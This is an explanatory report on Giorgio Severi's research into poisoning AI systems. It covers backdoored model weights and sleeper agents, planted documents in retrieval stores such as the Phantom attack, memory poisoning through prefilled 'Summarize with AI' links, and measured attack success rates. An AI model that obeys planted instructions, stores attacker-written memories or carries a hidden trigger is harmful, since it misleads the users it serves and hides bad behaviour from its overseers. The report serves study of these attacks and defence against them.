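# Giorgio Severi on data poisoning and the practical security of large language models

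## Who is Giorgio Severi, and what does he mean by poisoning?

Giorgio Severi is a senior AI safety researcher at Microsoft. He works on its AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses before others do. He specialises in poisoning, the deliberate corruption of what an AI system learns, looks up or remembers, so that it later behaves as an attacker wants. His Microsoft author page, *Giorgio Severi posts*, gives his particular focus as "risks related to poisoning and long-term memory".

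Across his work, Severi presents poisoning as a practical risk to AI systems that people already use, and one whose form depends on where the attacker's content is stored. This summary combines points from several sources. The first point is clearest in an interview on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), where Severi said he had expected attackers to need "much, much more time" before they exploited the memory of AI assistants for money. The second comes from comparing his joint papers, each of which deals with a different storage location.

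### Career and public record

Severi worked on malware before he turned to language models. He took his first two degrees at Sapienza University of Rome, wrote his master's thesis on classifying malware, and in 2018 began a doctorate at Northeastern University in Boston under Alina Oprea, who teaches machine learning security there. According to his résumé, he was an intern at the security company FireEye in the summer of 2019, where he developed backdoor attacks on malware classifiers, the programs that judge whether a file is malicious. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A backdoor in a malware classifier could let through any malicious file that contained a pattern the attacker had chosen.

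He spent the summers of 2021 and 2022 as an intern with Microsoft's machine learning red team, attacking large systems already in use to test how robust they were. SANS, a security training organisation, confirms that he finished his doctorate before joining Microsoft. It is less clear when he joined. He still listed Northeastern as his affiliation on a May 2024 paper, and by April 2025 he had led a case study for Microsoft's AI Red Team.

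Severi has made few public statements, most of them with others. A search found only one interview, a February 2026 appearance on his employer's podcast with a colleague, Noam Kochavi, in which he spoke only about assistant memory. He is a named author of two Microsoft security posts, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) and *Trained to betray*, a November post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) whose byline lists five people and two teams. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) credits him with leading its case study on memory poisoning, part of a larger project that Pete Bryan led.

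Severi shares equal first authorship of the two papers most relevant to this report. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) is about planted documents, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) is about backdoors in language models. His earlier academic papers mostly concern attacks on other kinds of machine learning. He also gave at least two conference talks, though his résumé is the only source for both. He spoke about backdoors in malware classifiers with Jim Meyer and Scott Coull at CAMLIS 2019, a conference on machine learning in security, and presented "Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning" with Will Pearce at Black Hat Europe 2021. A limited search found no later talk.

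Only Severi's podcast answers can be attributed to him alone. He shares the arguments in his papers with his co-authors, and an outsider can't tell who wrote which sentence. Microsoft posts without his name are evidence of the threats he studies but not of his opinions, even where his own team wrote them. He has made no solo statement about backdoored weights.

### From training text to a support assistant

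A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers set during training. Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable next time. The resulting model is fluent but still poor at following requests, so developers train it further on smaller collections of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and teach it to refuse harmful requests. This further training is called fine-tuning, and a business may do more of it to adapt the model to its own work.

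The finished model contains no information about today's prices or the person asking. An application supplies this information by assembling a new text for each reply from the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, and whatever else might help. The model processes all of it in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time.

A hypothetical firm, Calder Boilers, wants an assistant on its website. Its engineers choose an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, inspect and retrain, and fine-tune it on a few thousand conversations about heating repairs. They connect it to a document store that holds manuals, price lists and posts from Calder's customer forum. They switch on a memory feature so returning customers don't have to describe their boilers again. An attacker wants Calder's customers to call a fake repair line that collects card numbers.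 The attacker could plant the fake number in the model's weights, the document store or the memory.

### The weights

Suppose the repair conversations came from a free dataset that the attacker had published on a public website. Most of the conversations are genuine, but in some the customer mentions fault code F28 and the reply gives the fake number. A model trained on them learns to talk about boilers, and it also learns to give the fake number when it sees F28, which is the trigger. Calder's staff can test the assistant for weeks and see nothing wrong unless somebody happens to type that code. This is data poisoning in the strict sense, the deliberate corruption of the data a system learns from. The result is a sleeper agent, a language model with a backdoor, which behaves normally until the trigger appears.

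Bullwinkel and colleagues write this as a rule with an input x, an output y and a trigger T. If x does not contain T, the model draws y from its baseline distribution, p_b(y | x), which is its ordinary behaviour. If x contains T, it draws y from a target distribution, p_t(y | x), which the attacker chose. The target can be one fixed sentence or a class of outputs, such as insecure code.

The same paper also describes an attacker who controls the training and uploads a finished, backdoored model to an open repository, and another who plants web pages in the hope that someone's training run will collect them. A well-meaning user can also include poisoned data by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the economics favour the attacker, because training is so expensive that people share and reuse models, and one compromised model in wide use can reach many others downstream. Minnich and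 colleagues treat poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to run the attacker's code on a victim's machine through a coding agent, a model that writes and executes software.

An attacker who can alter a model's weights directly may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The paper does not name Severi.

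Poison in a model's weights lasts as long as the model is in use, and it may survive attempts to remove it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from sleeper agents. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect. Calder can't fix its model by finding and deleting a line of text. Its safest remedy is to discard the model and start again from a clean copy and clean data, but Calder first has to know that the model is poisoned. Severi and his co-authors built a scanner to help detect this.

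An attacker can also hide ordinary malicious code in a model's files, so that loading the model runs it. Microsoft treats conventional malware scanning as the first line of defence against this, but a learned backdoor contains no malicious code for a scanner to find.

### The document store

Getting the number into Calder's document store is far easier. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. As Chaudhari and colleagues describe it, a separate model, the retriever, splits the documents into passages and converts each passage D into a list of numbers, E_D, that represents its content. It converts the question Q into E_Q in the same way, computes a similarity score, sim(E_D, E_Q), for each passage, and selects the k highest-scoring passages. The application then pastes those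 passages into the context window.

Calder's forum feeds the store, so the attacker needs only a forum account and a post about fixing fault F28 that includes the fake number. When a customer asks about F28, that post may well be among the material the assistant uses to write its answer.

Chaudhari and colleagues considered a system that searches the files on a user's own computer. They list spam, spear phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person) and drive-by downloads as ways to slip a file in. If the system draws on the web instead, the attacker could publish a page or edit Wikipedia. The attacker does not need control of the computer or knowledge of the other documents in any of these cases. Chaudhari and colleagues used a single document in their own attack, built so that the retriever would pick it only when a question contained a chosen word or name. They call this a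 backdoor attack because it takes effect only when a trigger is present, although it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

As long as the forum post stays in the store, it harms every customer whose question brings it up. Deleting the post and the retriever's saved representation of it stops the assistant from fetching it again, without any retraining. But the post can be hard to find, because these stores can be very large and draw on many sources. Chaudhari and colleagues note that this makes the stores difficult to clean or to trace to their origins.

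### The memory

The assistant writes its own memory from its conversations with customers, whereas staff and forum users fill Calder's document store. The two can otherwise be much alike. Severi said on the podcast that an agent's memory might be a vector database (the kind of index a retriever searches), a store of conversation summaries or a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). He defined memory poisoning as "a deliberate corruption of the persistent state of an AI agent". When the agent later fetches the planted entry into its context window, it acts on the entry because it has "no reliable way to distinguish it from benign data".

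The attacker doesn't need access to Calder's systems or its forum for this. A coupon website could have a button that opens Calder's assistant with a message already filled in, which asks about a discount and then asks the assistant to remember the fake number as Calder's repair line. If the assistant complied, one click by a customer would be enough. Microsoft (2026), in a post credited to Kochavi and two colleagues, documents real businesses using such links to promote themselves. It also warns of instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages, and of tricks that get users to paste in a harmful prompt themselves.

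Severi emphasized most that the attacker introduces the content once, and the agent can act on it repeatedly, long afterwards. The entry would normally affect only the customer who clicked. He added that an attack on one agent could reach another that shares its memory store, though this would depend heavily on the implementation and its safeguards.

Users can delete a poisoned memory in a few seconds, but they may never suspect that anything is wrong. Most assistants let users view their saved memories and delete them one by one, according to Microsoft. Severi expects people to get into the habit of checking, which he called "memory hygiene". That seems a lot to ask of ordinary customers, and the taxonomy that includes his case study places more of the work on developers. Microsoft recommends validating every memory update externally, limiting which parts of the system can reach the memory,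 and controlling the format of what goes into it.

### Poisoning and prompt injection

The coupon link is also a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in text it reads. When the podcast's host, Sherrod DeGrippo, asked how prompt injection differs from memory poisoning, Severi said that the consequences can be similar, but that prompt injection is "somewhat transient", while memory poisoning persists from one session to the next. If a customer pastes an email containing the fake number into a chat, the assistant may repeat the number in that chat, but the number won't carry over to a new one. If the email also tells the assistant to remember the number, and it does, the number will carry over.

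The categories overlap because attackers can use injection, in which planted text gets a model to obey it, to achieve poisoning, which is corruption that stays in the system. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which names no individual authors, reports that red teamers frequently encountered both, often in combination, over twelve months of attacks on deployed agents. A single successful injection was enough to plant instructions in an agent's memory, and the agent then carried them into later sessions by itself.

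Severi used the phrase "persistent state" only in defining memory poisoning. But weights and document stores persist too, so the phrase is probably the best short explanation of why he treats all three as one subject. The differences between them help Calder trace the fake number. If only one customer keeps hearing it, her saved memories are the place to look. If everyone who mentions F28 hears it, an engineer can switch off retrieval and ask again from a new account. If the number still comes back, the problem is probably in the model itself.

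## How do real attackers differ from those in academic papers?

Much of the research on attacking machine learning assumes an attacker with more access or control than a criminal would normally have, such as a full copy of the victim's model or the power to choose the labels on its training examples. Severi's two main poisoning papers from his doctoral years assume an attacker without some of these powers. Both papers are dated, since they are about classifiers rather than language models, but they show what kind of attacker he and his co-authors found plausible before he joined Microsoft as a researcher.

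### Poisoned files and network traffic

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, started from how security companies get their training data. The companies need tens to hundreds of millions of files, so they rely on crowd-sourced feeds to which anyone can upload. Pools of antivirus engines label the files. An attacker can therefore contribute a file but cannot choose whether it is labeled malicious.

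The attack works within that limit. The attacker takes harmless programs, sets a few of their measurable properties (features) to a chosen pattern of values, and uploads them. The engines correctly label them harmless. A company trains on them, and its classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of harmless software. Later the attacker puts the same pattern into malware. If F is a classifier trained on clean data and F_b is the poisoned one, the attacker wants F_b(X) = F(X) for ordinary files X, so that nobody notices the attack, and F_b(X_b) = 0, meaning "harmless", for files X_b that carry the pattern. Severi and his co-authors chose the pattern using SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each feature contributed to a classifier's decision.

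They tested this on EMBER, a public dataset that describes 1.1 million Windows files by 2,351 features each. They poisoned 1% of the training set, or 6,000 files, for a classifier built from many small decision trees. The table shows how much backdoored malware the classifier still caught. They used only malware that the clean classifier recognised, so the starting figure is 100%.

| What the attacker could do | Backdoored malware still caught |
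|---|---|
| Change any feature, with full knowledge of the model and data | under 3% |
| Change 17 features, and query the model without seeing inside it | about 45% |
| Change 17 features, with no access to the model | about 55% |
| The same, with a fifth of the training data and a stealthier pattern | about 89% |

The lower rows are closer to what an outsider could do than the first row, though the first is the kind of result that gets a paper noticed. The file format limits the attacker to 17 features. Most of EMBER's features are hashes, which are hard to control by editing a program, and several others change together. Even with those 17, only 61–66% of the successfully altered malware still worked as malware. At commercial scale, poisoning 1% of the training data would mean uploading at least 100,000 files. The attacker must also know which features the victim uses, a limitation acknowledged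 in the paper.

Severi and his co-authors found the stealthier pattern very hard to filter out. An anomaly detector removed all 6,000 poisoned files made with simpler patterns but only about 200 of those made with the stealthier one.

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) restricted the attacker further. The target was a classifier that flags malicious traffic in logs of network connections. The attacker could add connections but could not alter or remove anyone else's, had no control over labels, and held only a small sample of similar data. In one version, the attacker could query the classifier. In another, the attacker made no queries and guessed which features were important by training a decision tree on the sample. The version without queries did at least as well on average, so an attacker could skip them and avoid their expense and the risk of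 discovery.

Poisoning 0.1% of the training data made the classifier let through up to 70% of the malicious test traffic carrying the trigger. Poisoning 1% raised that to as much as 95%. But when the classifier used features that another neural network had learned from the raw logs, it let through only 6.6% at 1% poisoning and 63.4% at 10%. The researchers also warned that some of the connections their generator produced might violate the rules of real network protocols.

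In the network paper, Severi and colleagues wrote that the threat of an attacker who trains a model and hands it to the victim was "rapidly becoming obsolete", at least in cybersecurity, because vendors no longer trusted outside models. But companies now routinely build on language model weights they have downloaded, and *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which Severi co-wrote three years later, is largely about this threat.

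Both papers measure what a limited attacker could achieve on public research data. Real attackers may not go to that trouble because, according to the Microsoft team, they mostly have easier options.

### Breaking a system without gradients

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's AI Red Team learned from attacking the company's products. Severi is one of 26 authors. The paper's second lesson is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system".

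Suppose an attacker has an input x, made of numbers, and a score L(x) that falls as the model gets closer to the output the attacker wants. The gradient ∇L(x) lists how fast the score would change if each number in x rose slightly. The attacker repeatedly shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the score, x′ = x − η∇L(x), where η sets the size of the step. Words can't change by small amounts, so an attacker targeting a language model typically uses the gradient to shortlist promising substitutions and then tests them. Calculating a gradient directly requires the model's weights and, for a large model, a lot of computation.

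Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that most commercial systems don't give outsiders the access to a model's internals that gradient methods need, and that basic techniques often work as well or better. Some vision models, for instance, followed harmful instructions that a tester had written over an image. Handwritten jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety training, also circulate on forums far more than the odd-looking strings that gradient methods produce.

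The slogan is the title of a 2022 position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry. In the slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues say they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers looked more closely at a few of the rest, they found decades-old tricks.

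They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

### The model and the application

Testing a model means sending it inputs and judging its outputs, while testing an application means attacking everything an intruder could reach, including the filters around the model, the databases, the code that handles uploads and the accounts the application runs under. A prompt that works against a model on its own may be blocked by an application's filter, and an application can be vulnerable even if its model passes every test.

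The clearest example in the 100-products paper is an AI service that processed video. It used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common free program for handling video files, with a known type of flaw called server-side request forgery. An attacker could upload a specially made video that made the service's server request internal resources closed to outsiders. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. If Calder Boilers let customers upload videos of their leaking boilers, its system could have the same flaw, and testing the language model would not reveal it.

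The model and the software around it can also fail together. In another operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of an application's internal functions, planted instructions that got the model to write a script calling them, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw the general rule that developers must assume a language model given untrusted input "will produce arbitrary output". The programmer Willison (2025), in a favourable response to the paper, identified that sentence as the core of the problem and took it to mean that anyone who controls more than a few sentences of a model's input can make it output anything.

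A system can also be harder to attack than the model inside it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including the floods of queries that many academic attacks depend on, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. But of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78 considered only deep learning. Severi's malware paper, published at one of those conferences in 2021, attacked decision trees and other older methods as well as deep learning, but it tested classifiers without the other protections a security product would have.

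Severi's team at Microsoft held this system-level view before he worked there. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, a Microsoft paper by Evtimov, Cui and colleagues first posted in 2020, called for a systems view of attacks on machine learning. Anderson (2021), a Microsoft red-teamer, described the gap between research and practice in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, some months before Severi's first internship at the company.

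Severi did not discuss the matter on the podcast. He is the sole author of his doctoral thesis, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (2024), but it is about how models learn. The best sign that he shares the view is the work he chose to co-author, such as *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), on which he was the second of eight authors.

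### Raising the attacker's cost

The last of the eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow an idea from ordinary computer security, that a sufficiently well-funded attacker can defeat any system. The defender's realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it would bring in. For language models, they point to a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing some output, a long enough prompt can draw it out. Safety training can make such a prompt harder to find, but it can't guarantee that none exists.

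The team compares prompt injection to the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, letting an attacker take control. Buffer overflows were a widespread problem in the early 2000s. Programmers never eliminated them, but safer design and defence in depth, the use of several independent protections, made them much harder to exploit. The team expects the same to happen with prompt injection. The comparison may make this forecast look stronger than it is, because a programmer can check the length of an input exactly but has no comparably exact way to separate an instruction from ordinary text.

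Severi was already thinking about attackers' budgets in 2021, when he and Pearce promised in the abstract of their Black Hat talk to help professional attackers work out whether an attack would take "months or minutes" and whether it was worth it. A year later, *Bad Citrus* (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022) measured an attacker's cost in queries, since the owners of most deployed models charge for each query and may notice if there are too many. This was unusually practical for the field, although Apruzzese and colleagues would call it incomplete. They found that only three of the 88 papers they reviewed gave any cost in money, and that none counted human effort, which a query count can miss. In the phishing contest, the team that used the fewest queries was the last to submit its solution.

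### Where the argument is weak

Red-team operations aren't a sample of real attacks. Microsoft decided what to test, and its testers are skilled employees whose job is to find weaknesses. When one of them succeeds with a handwritten prompt, this shows that an easy attack existed, but not how many criminals used it or what else they tried. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) had already warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The 100-products paper avoids that mistake by stating that the work never ends.

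The phishing data are closer to real crime, but they cover only pages about which the detector was uncertain. They would omit a page that someone had optimised well enough to make the detector confident it was harmless. Incident databases have a similar problem, because a victim may never find out how a subtle attack worked. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge these limits, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

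Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the 100-products paper, and later work on the slogan is mixed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases, so it adds little independent evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection by modeling an attacker who changes files at random and keeps the best results. It nevertheless found that the gradient was good at identifying which parts of a file to change, and that searching beyond a certain point added little.

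Attackers can also partly work around a lack of access to the target by computing gradients on a similar model and trying the resulting attacks on the real one. *Bad Citrus* is about choosing the best stand-in. Across 13 image classifiers, attacks generally transferred better between models that a similarity measure rated as close, with an average correlation of −0.594 between distance and success. Measuring a new target took 128,000 queries in the standard version and 32,000 in a reduced one. Both are far more than the 320 queries of the phishing contest, though the tasks were different and the attacker has to measure each target only once.

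Attackers don't face this obstacle with open-weight models. In *AI Research*, an online list of his papers, Russinovich describes a 2026 paper he wrote with Severi and others, in which they removed much of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it with a single unlabelled prompt. Fine-tuning uses gradients, and here it needed hardly any data. He also lists a 2026 paper by four of the 100-products authors, not including Severi, who trained a model to write attack prompts that also worked on other models. Such a model is expensive to train but may not be expensive to use afterwards.

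Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that resource-intensive attacks are rare because jailbreaking most models currently takes few resources. By that reasoning, the slogan won't stay true, because attackers with enough to gain should move to harder attacks as defenders block the easy ones. It therefore makes sense to fix the outdated video library and the unguarded prompt first, and to keep studying the harder attacks.

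Poisoning is hard to place in that order because the effort it takes varies so much. In their 2021 slides, Pearce and Severi recommended it to attackers who "understand the model and have access", which fits poisoning training data. Planting a sentence in an assistant's memory can take just a link, which may be why businesses were doing it much sooner than Severi had expected.

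## Can attackers poison what an application retrieves or remembers?

Attackers can poison both, though their success rate depends heavily on the system. The evidence on retrieval comes from laboratory tests. The evidence on memory also includes a real case in which companies tried to get AI assistants to favour them.

### One document and a chosen word

Severi and his co-authors designed the 2024 *Phantom* attack so that an application uses a single planted document only when a question contains the trigger. The rest of the question should make no difference. They chose triggers that people will type anyway, such as the name of a brand or a celebrity.

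Simply repeating the name in the document failed, because the retriever never picked it. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore composed part of the passage by optimisation. They took n ordinary questions, made a copy of each with the trigger t added, and searched for a passage p that gave a low value of

L = (1/n) Σ [sim(E_p, E_q) − sim(E_p, E_q+t)]

The first term is the passage's similarity to a question q without the trigger, and the second is its similarity to the same question with the trigger. A low L means the passage is similar to questions containing the trigger and dissimilar to the others. The search swaps tokens one at a time, using the retriever's gradients to shortlist replacements. The rest of the passage contains the attacker's instruction to the language model and, if the model's safety training blocks that instruction, a second optimised string to overcome it. *Phantom* is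 a gradient attack, a type that Severi and his Microsoft co-authors later described as mostly unnecessary.

The researchers used a store of more than 8 million passages and tested each trigger with 25 real questions in each of three runs. The attack made four small open-weight models refuse to answer 66.7% to 100% of the time. That range overstates the attack's effect, since two of the models already refused about half of these questions without it. The results for biased answers are more convincing because the models never opened with a declaration of hatred for the brand or person unless attacked, and did so 80% to 96% of the time when they were. The attack was much less successful at getting a model to threaten the user, which it did 28% of the time.

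The refusal attack also transferred to two proprietary models whose gradients the researchers could not compute, working 50.7% to 68% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.7% to 25.3% on GPT-4. The researchers also attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA application that searches a user's own files, without knowing how its retriever worked, and reported the problem to NVIDIA. All these models are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to present risk.

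### Later tests of retrieval attacks

Two groups re-ran *Phantom* in 2025 and got very different results. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports a 0% success rate on five standard question sets, "despite faithful reproduction". On one of them, Natural Questions, the retrieval score was also zero, so the attack failed before reaching the language model. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) planted five documents where the original attack used one, and succeeded 24% to 60% of the time against Llama 2. The groups used different retrievers and similarity measures. Kim's group used the dot product, which Zhang's group found generally makes attacks easier, and this may explain part of the gap.

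Cruder attacks did better. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a planted instruction aimed at one known question worked 94% of the time on Natural Questions, without using gradients. Passages of plausible misinformation succeeded 62% of the time against the original store, but only 11% after the researchers added more passages with the correct answer, and 3% after they added more still. So a firm with several good manuals on the same fault is probably safer than one with a single forum post.

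It is less clear how well filtering works. The optimised part of a *Phantom* document reads like gibberish, and Kim and colleagues removed every such document with a simple test that uses a language model to measure how improbable the text is. When an attack used more fluent wording, the same test caught only 21% to 62% of the documents, although the researchers' own filter still caught them all. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, give a reason to distrust many published scores. At least 8 of the 21 evaluations they surveyed used test poison that repeated the target question word for word, which makes it easy to spot. When they deleted the repeated question from one attack's passages, the retriever still fetched 93% of them, but the share that a published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

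Ordinary operating conditions also make attacks harder. Splitting documents into passages can break up the planted text, and users don't phrase questions as the attacker expects. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that slight rephrasing could halve an attack's success. Without access to the target system, they then trained a language model to write poison that survives these conditions, and it was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at planting false answers.

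In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested a simple defence that combines search by meaning with keyword search. His attack worked only if the search retrieved two documents together, which happened in 38% of 50 attempts with search by meaning alone and in none with the combination. Attacks tuned to beat both kinds of search still got through 20% to 44% of the time. When he put the poisoned documents directly into the context window, GPT-5.3 gave out the attacker's instructions in 46.7% of 15 scenarios and Llama 4 in 93.3%. The samples are small, but a recent model can't be relied on to ignore a poisoned document once the retriever has fetched it.

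### Severi's account of memory

On the Microsoft podcast, Severi said memory poisoning persists because memory is designed to carry information from one session to the next, so that an assistant can build up knowledge of its user. Attackers exploit this by planting entries, which the agent treats like any others. He called the gap between the planting and its later effects a "temporal decoupling".

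When the host asked how this compared with manipulating search rankings, Severi said that a manipulated search result misleads someone once, whereas a planted memory can bias an agent's suggestions repeatedly. He added that the same technique could plant falsehoods far more dangerous than a commercial preference.

Severi warns about memory shared between agents, and a similar risk arises when people share an assistant's memory. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes workplace assistants that build a common memory from everyone's messages in a group chat. One member, or an intruder using a member's account, could then influence the answers everyone else gets.

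### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

Noam Kochavi, Severi's fellow guest on the podcast, said he found the real case while searching emails and messages for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. These links are an intended feature, and the assistant runs the prompt under the user's login. Many of the links were innocent, but one prompt contained the word "remember". It came from an education company whose website had "Summarize with AI" buttons for all the major assistants. Clicking one sent the assistant a prompt to summarise the article and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

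The researchers then widened their search and, over 60 days, found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to insert whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Free tools generate the buttons, so a website owner needs no technical skill. Microsoft credits the research to its Defender security team, with contributions from Kochavi, Shaked Ilan and Sarah Wolstencroft; Severi only commented on it.

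Severi called the discovery "a little bit shocking". The AI Red Team had worked on agent memory for some time and knew such attacks were possible, but the speed surprised him.

The count covers only attempts, because the Defender researchers read the prompts inside the links but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. Their post shows a made-up website appearing in an assistant's saved memories after a click, so storage could happen, but they give no rate. Microsoft also notes that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases its staff could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The evidence establishes that the companies tried to influence assistants' memory, but Severi's description of memory being "exploited in the wild" is a little stronger than it allows.

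### How often planted memories work

Experiments in 2026 supply some of the missing rates, though for different attacks. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in documents that a user might ask an assistant to read, such as news articles, legal filings and code. The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it:

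P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

They compared two ways of planting a memory. One added a fabricated user review to the document. The other used a reusable text that one language model had improved over many rounds while a second criticised its failures. The table shows how often assistants that manage their own memory stored a false belief or preference. The last column gives the results when the assistant had instructions not to form memories from outside content and labels marked that content as untrusted.

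| Model | Fabricated review | Optimised text | Optimised text, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 68.2% |

A stored memory affects a conversation only if the assistant later retrieves and uses it. GPT-5.5 retrieved the memory 92% of the time when a later question was on a related topic, and the memory affected the conversation in 54% of those cases. Combined with the 99.8% storage rate, this gives an overall success rate of about 50%. Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues report overall success rates on related topics of 41% to 74% for beliefs and preferences, and 3% to 66% for memories meant to change an agent's actions. On unrelated topics, the rate never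 exceeded 5%. A memory that promotes a boiler company would therefore mainly affect conversations about boilers, which are the ones the company wants to influence.

The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. These results show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked.

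Attackers face a further obstacle when memory software rewrites its input. The software drops remarks that seem unimportant and splits others into separate facts, which can separate a trigger from the false information attached to it. Wang and colleagues found that earlier attacks succeeded at most 31% of the time against three such systems, and often not at all. Their own attack links the trigger and the falsehood in one natural statement and makes the trigger look like a name, because the software tends to copy names unchanged. It succeeded 77% to 95% of the time with a single planted entry. The success rate stayed between 82% and 89% with each of six other language models running the agent, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

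Neither experiment reproduces the buttons, which put the instruction into what looks like the user's own message. An assistant has more reason to follow its user than a sentence in a document. The nearest comparison may be a control test in which Wang and colleagues told the agent something false in conversation, with no trigger. The three memory systems stored the false statement 87% to 100% of the time. So the companies' crude prompts could have worked quite well on an assistant with no specific protection, but nobody has published their success rate.

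### Guardrails and memory hygiene

Severi named one other defence on the podcast besides users' "memory hygiene": the guardrails that the major providers and developers of agents were building, on which he expected a lot to depend. Kochavi suggested that users ask the assistant why it made an odd recommendation and what its source was. Microsoft also advises them to check where a link leads before clicking, and to clear the assistant's memory from time to time if they have clicked on questionable links.

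These are sensible habits, but Microsoft concedes in the same post that even users who suspected something wouldn't know how to check or fix it. A planted entry may not look suspicious either, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories work best when they resemble useful context, such as a preference or a routine requirement. A user who sees a brand preference in a list of forty entries may well assume that she once mentioned it. In a shared workplace memory, she may not even know which colleague an entry came from.

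Microsoft published searches that a company's security staff can run over email, Teams messages and records of clicked links to find prompts containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". The searches catch only obvious wording, but they don't depend on each employee being careful.

Providers can do more, but the results are uneven, as the last column of the table shows. The defence that stopped nearly every attack on GPT-5.5 still let DeepSeek V4-Pro store two-thirds of them. Another defence, a set of instructions refined by automatic search, cut the rate for Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when Pulipaka and colleagues let the attack adapt to it. Labelling outside content as untrusted would also do little about the buttons, because their instructions arrive as the user's own words. For those, the provider would need a different rule, for example that a prompt filled in by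 a link can't write to memory until the user has seen and approved the proposed entry. The user would then make one decision when she clicks, which is much more realistic than expecting her to find the entry weeks later.

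## Can poisoned model weights be caught before they do harm?

Poisoned weights can sometimes be caught before they do harm. Severi and five Microsoft colleagues built a scanner that caught most of the poisoned models they tried it on, but most of those models contained the same simple backdoor. A user who suspects a planted memory can read the list of saved memories, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so finding poison there requires indirect methods.

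### Why the threat is realistic

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues base their case on the two openings for attackers described earlier, training on web text and the reuse of shared models, and on a newer one. Models increasingly work as agents with tools and access to sensitive data, so a backdoor that could once only make a model produce bad text can now make it take actions.
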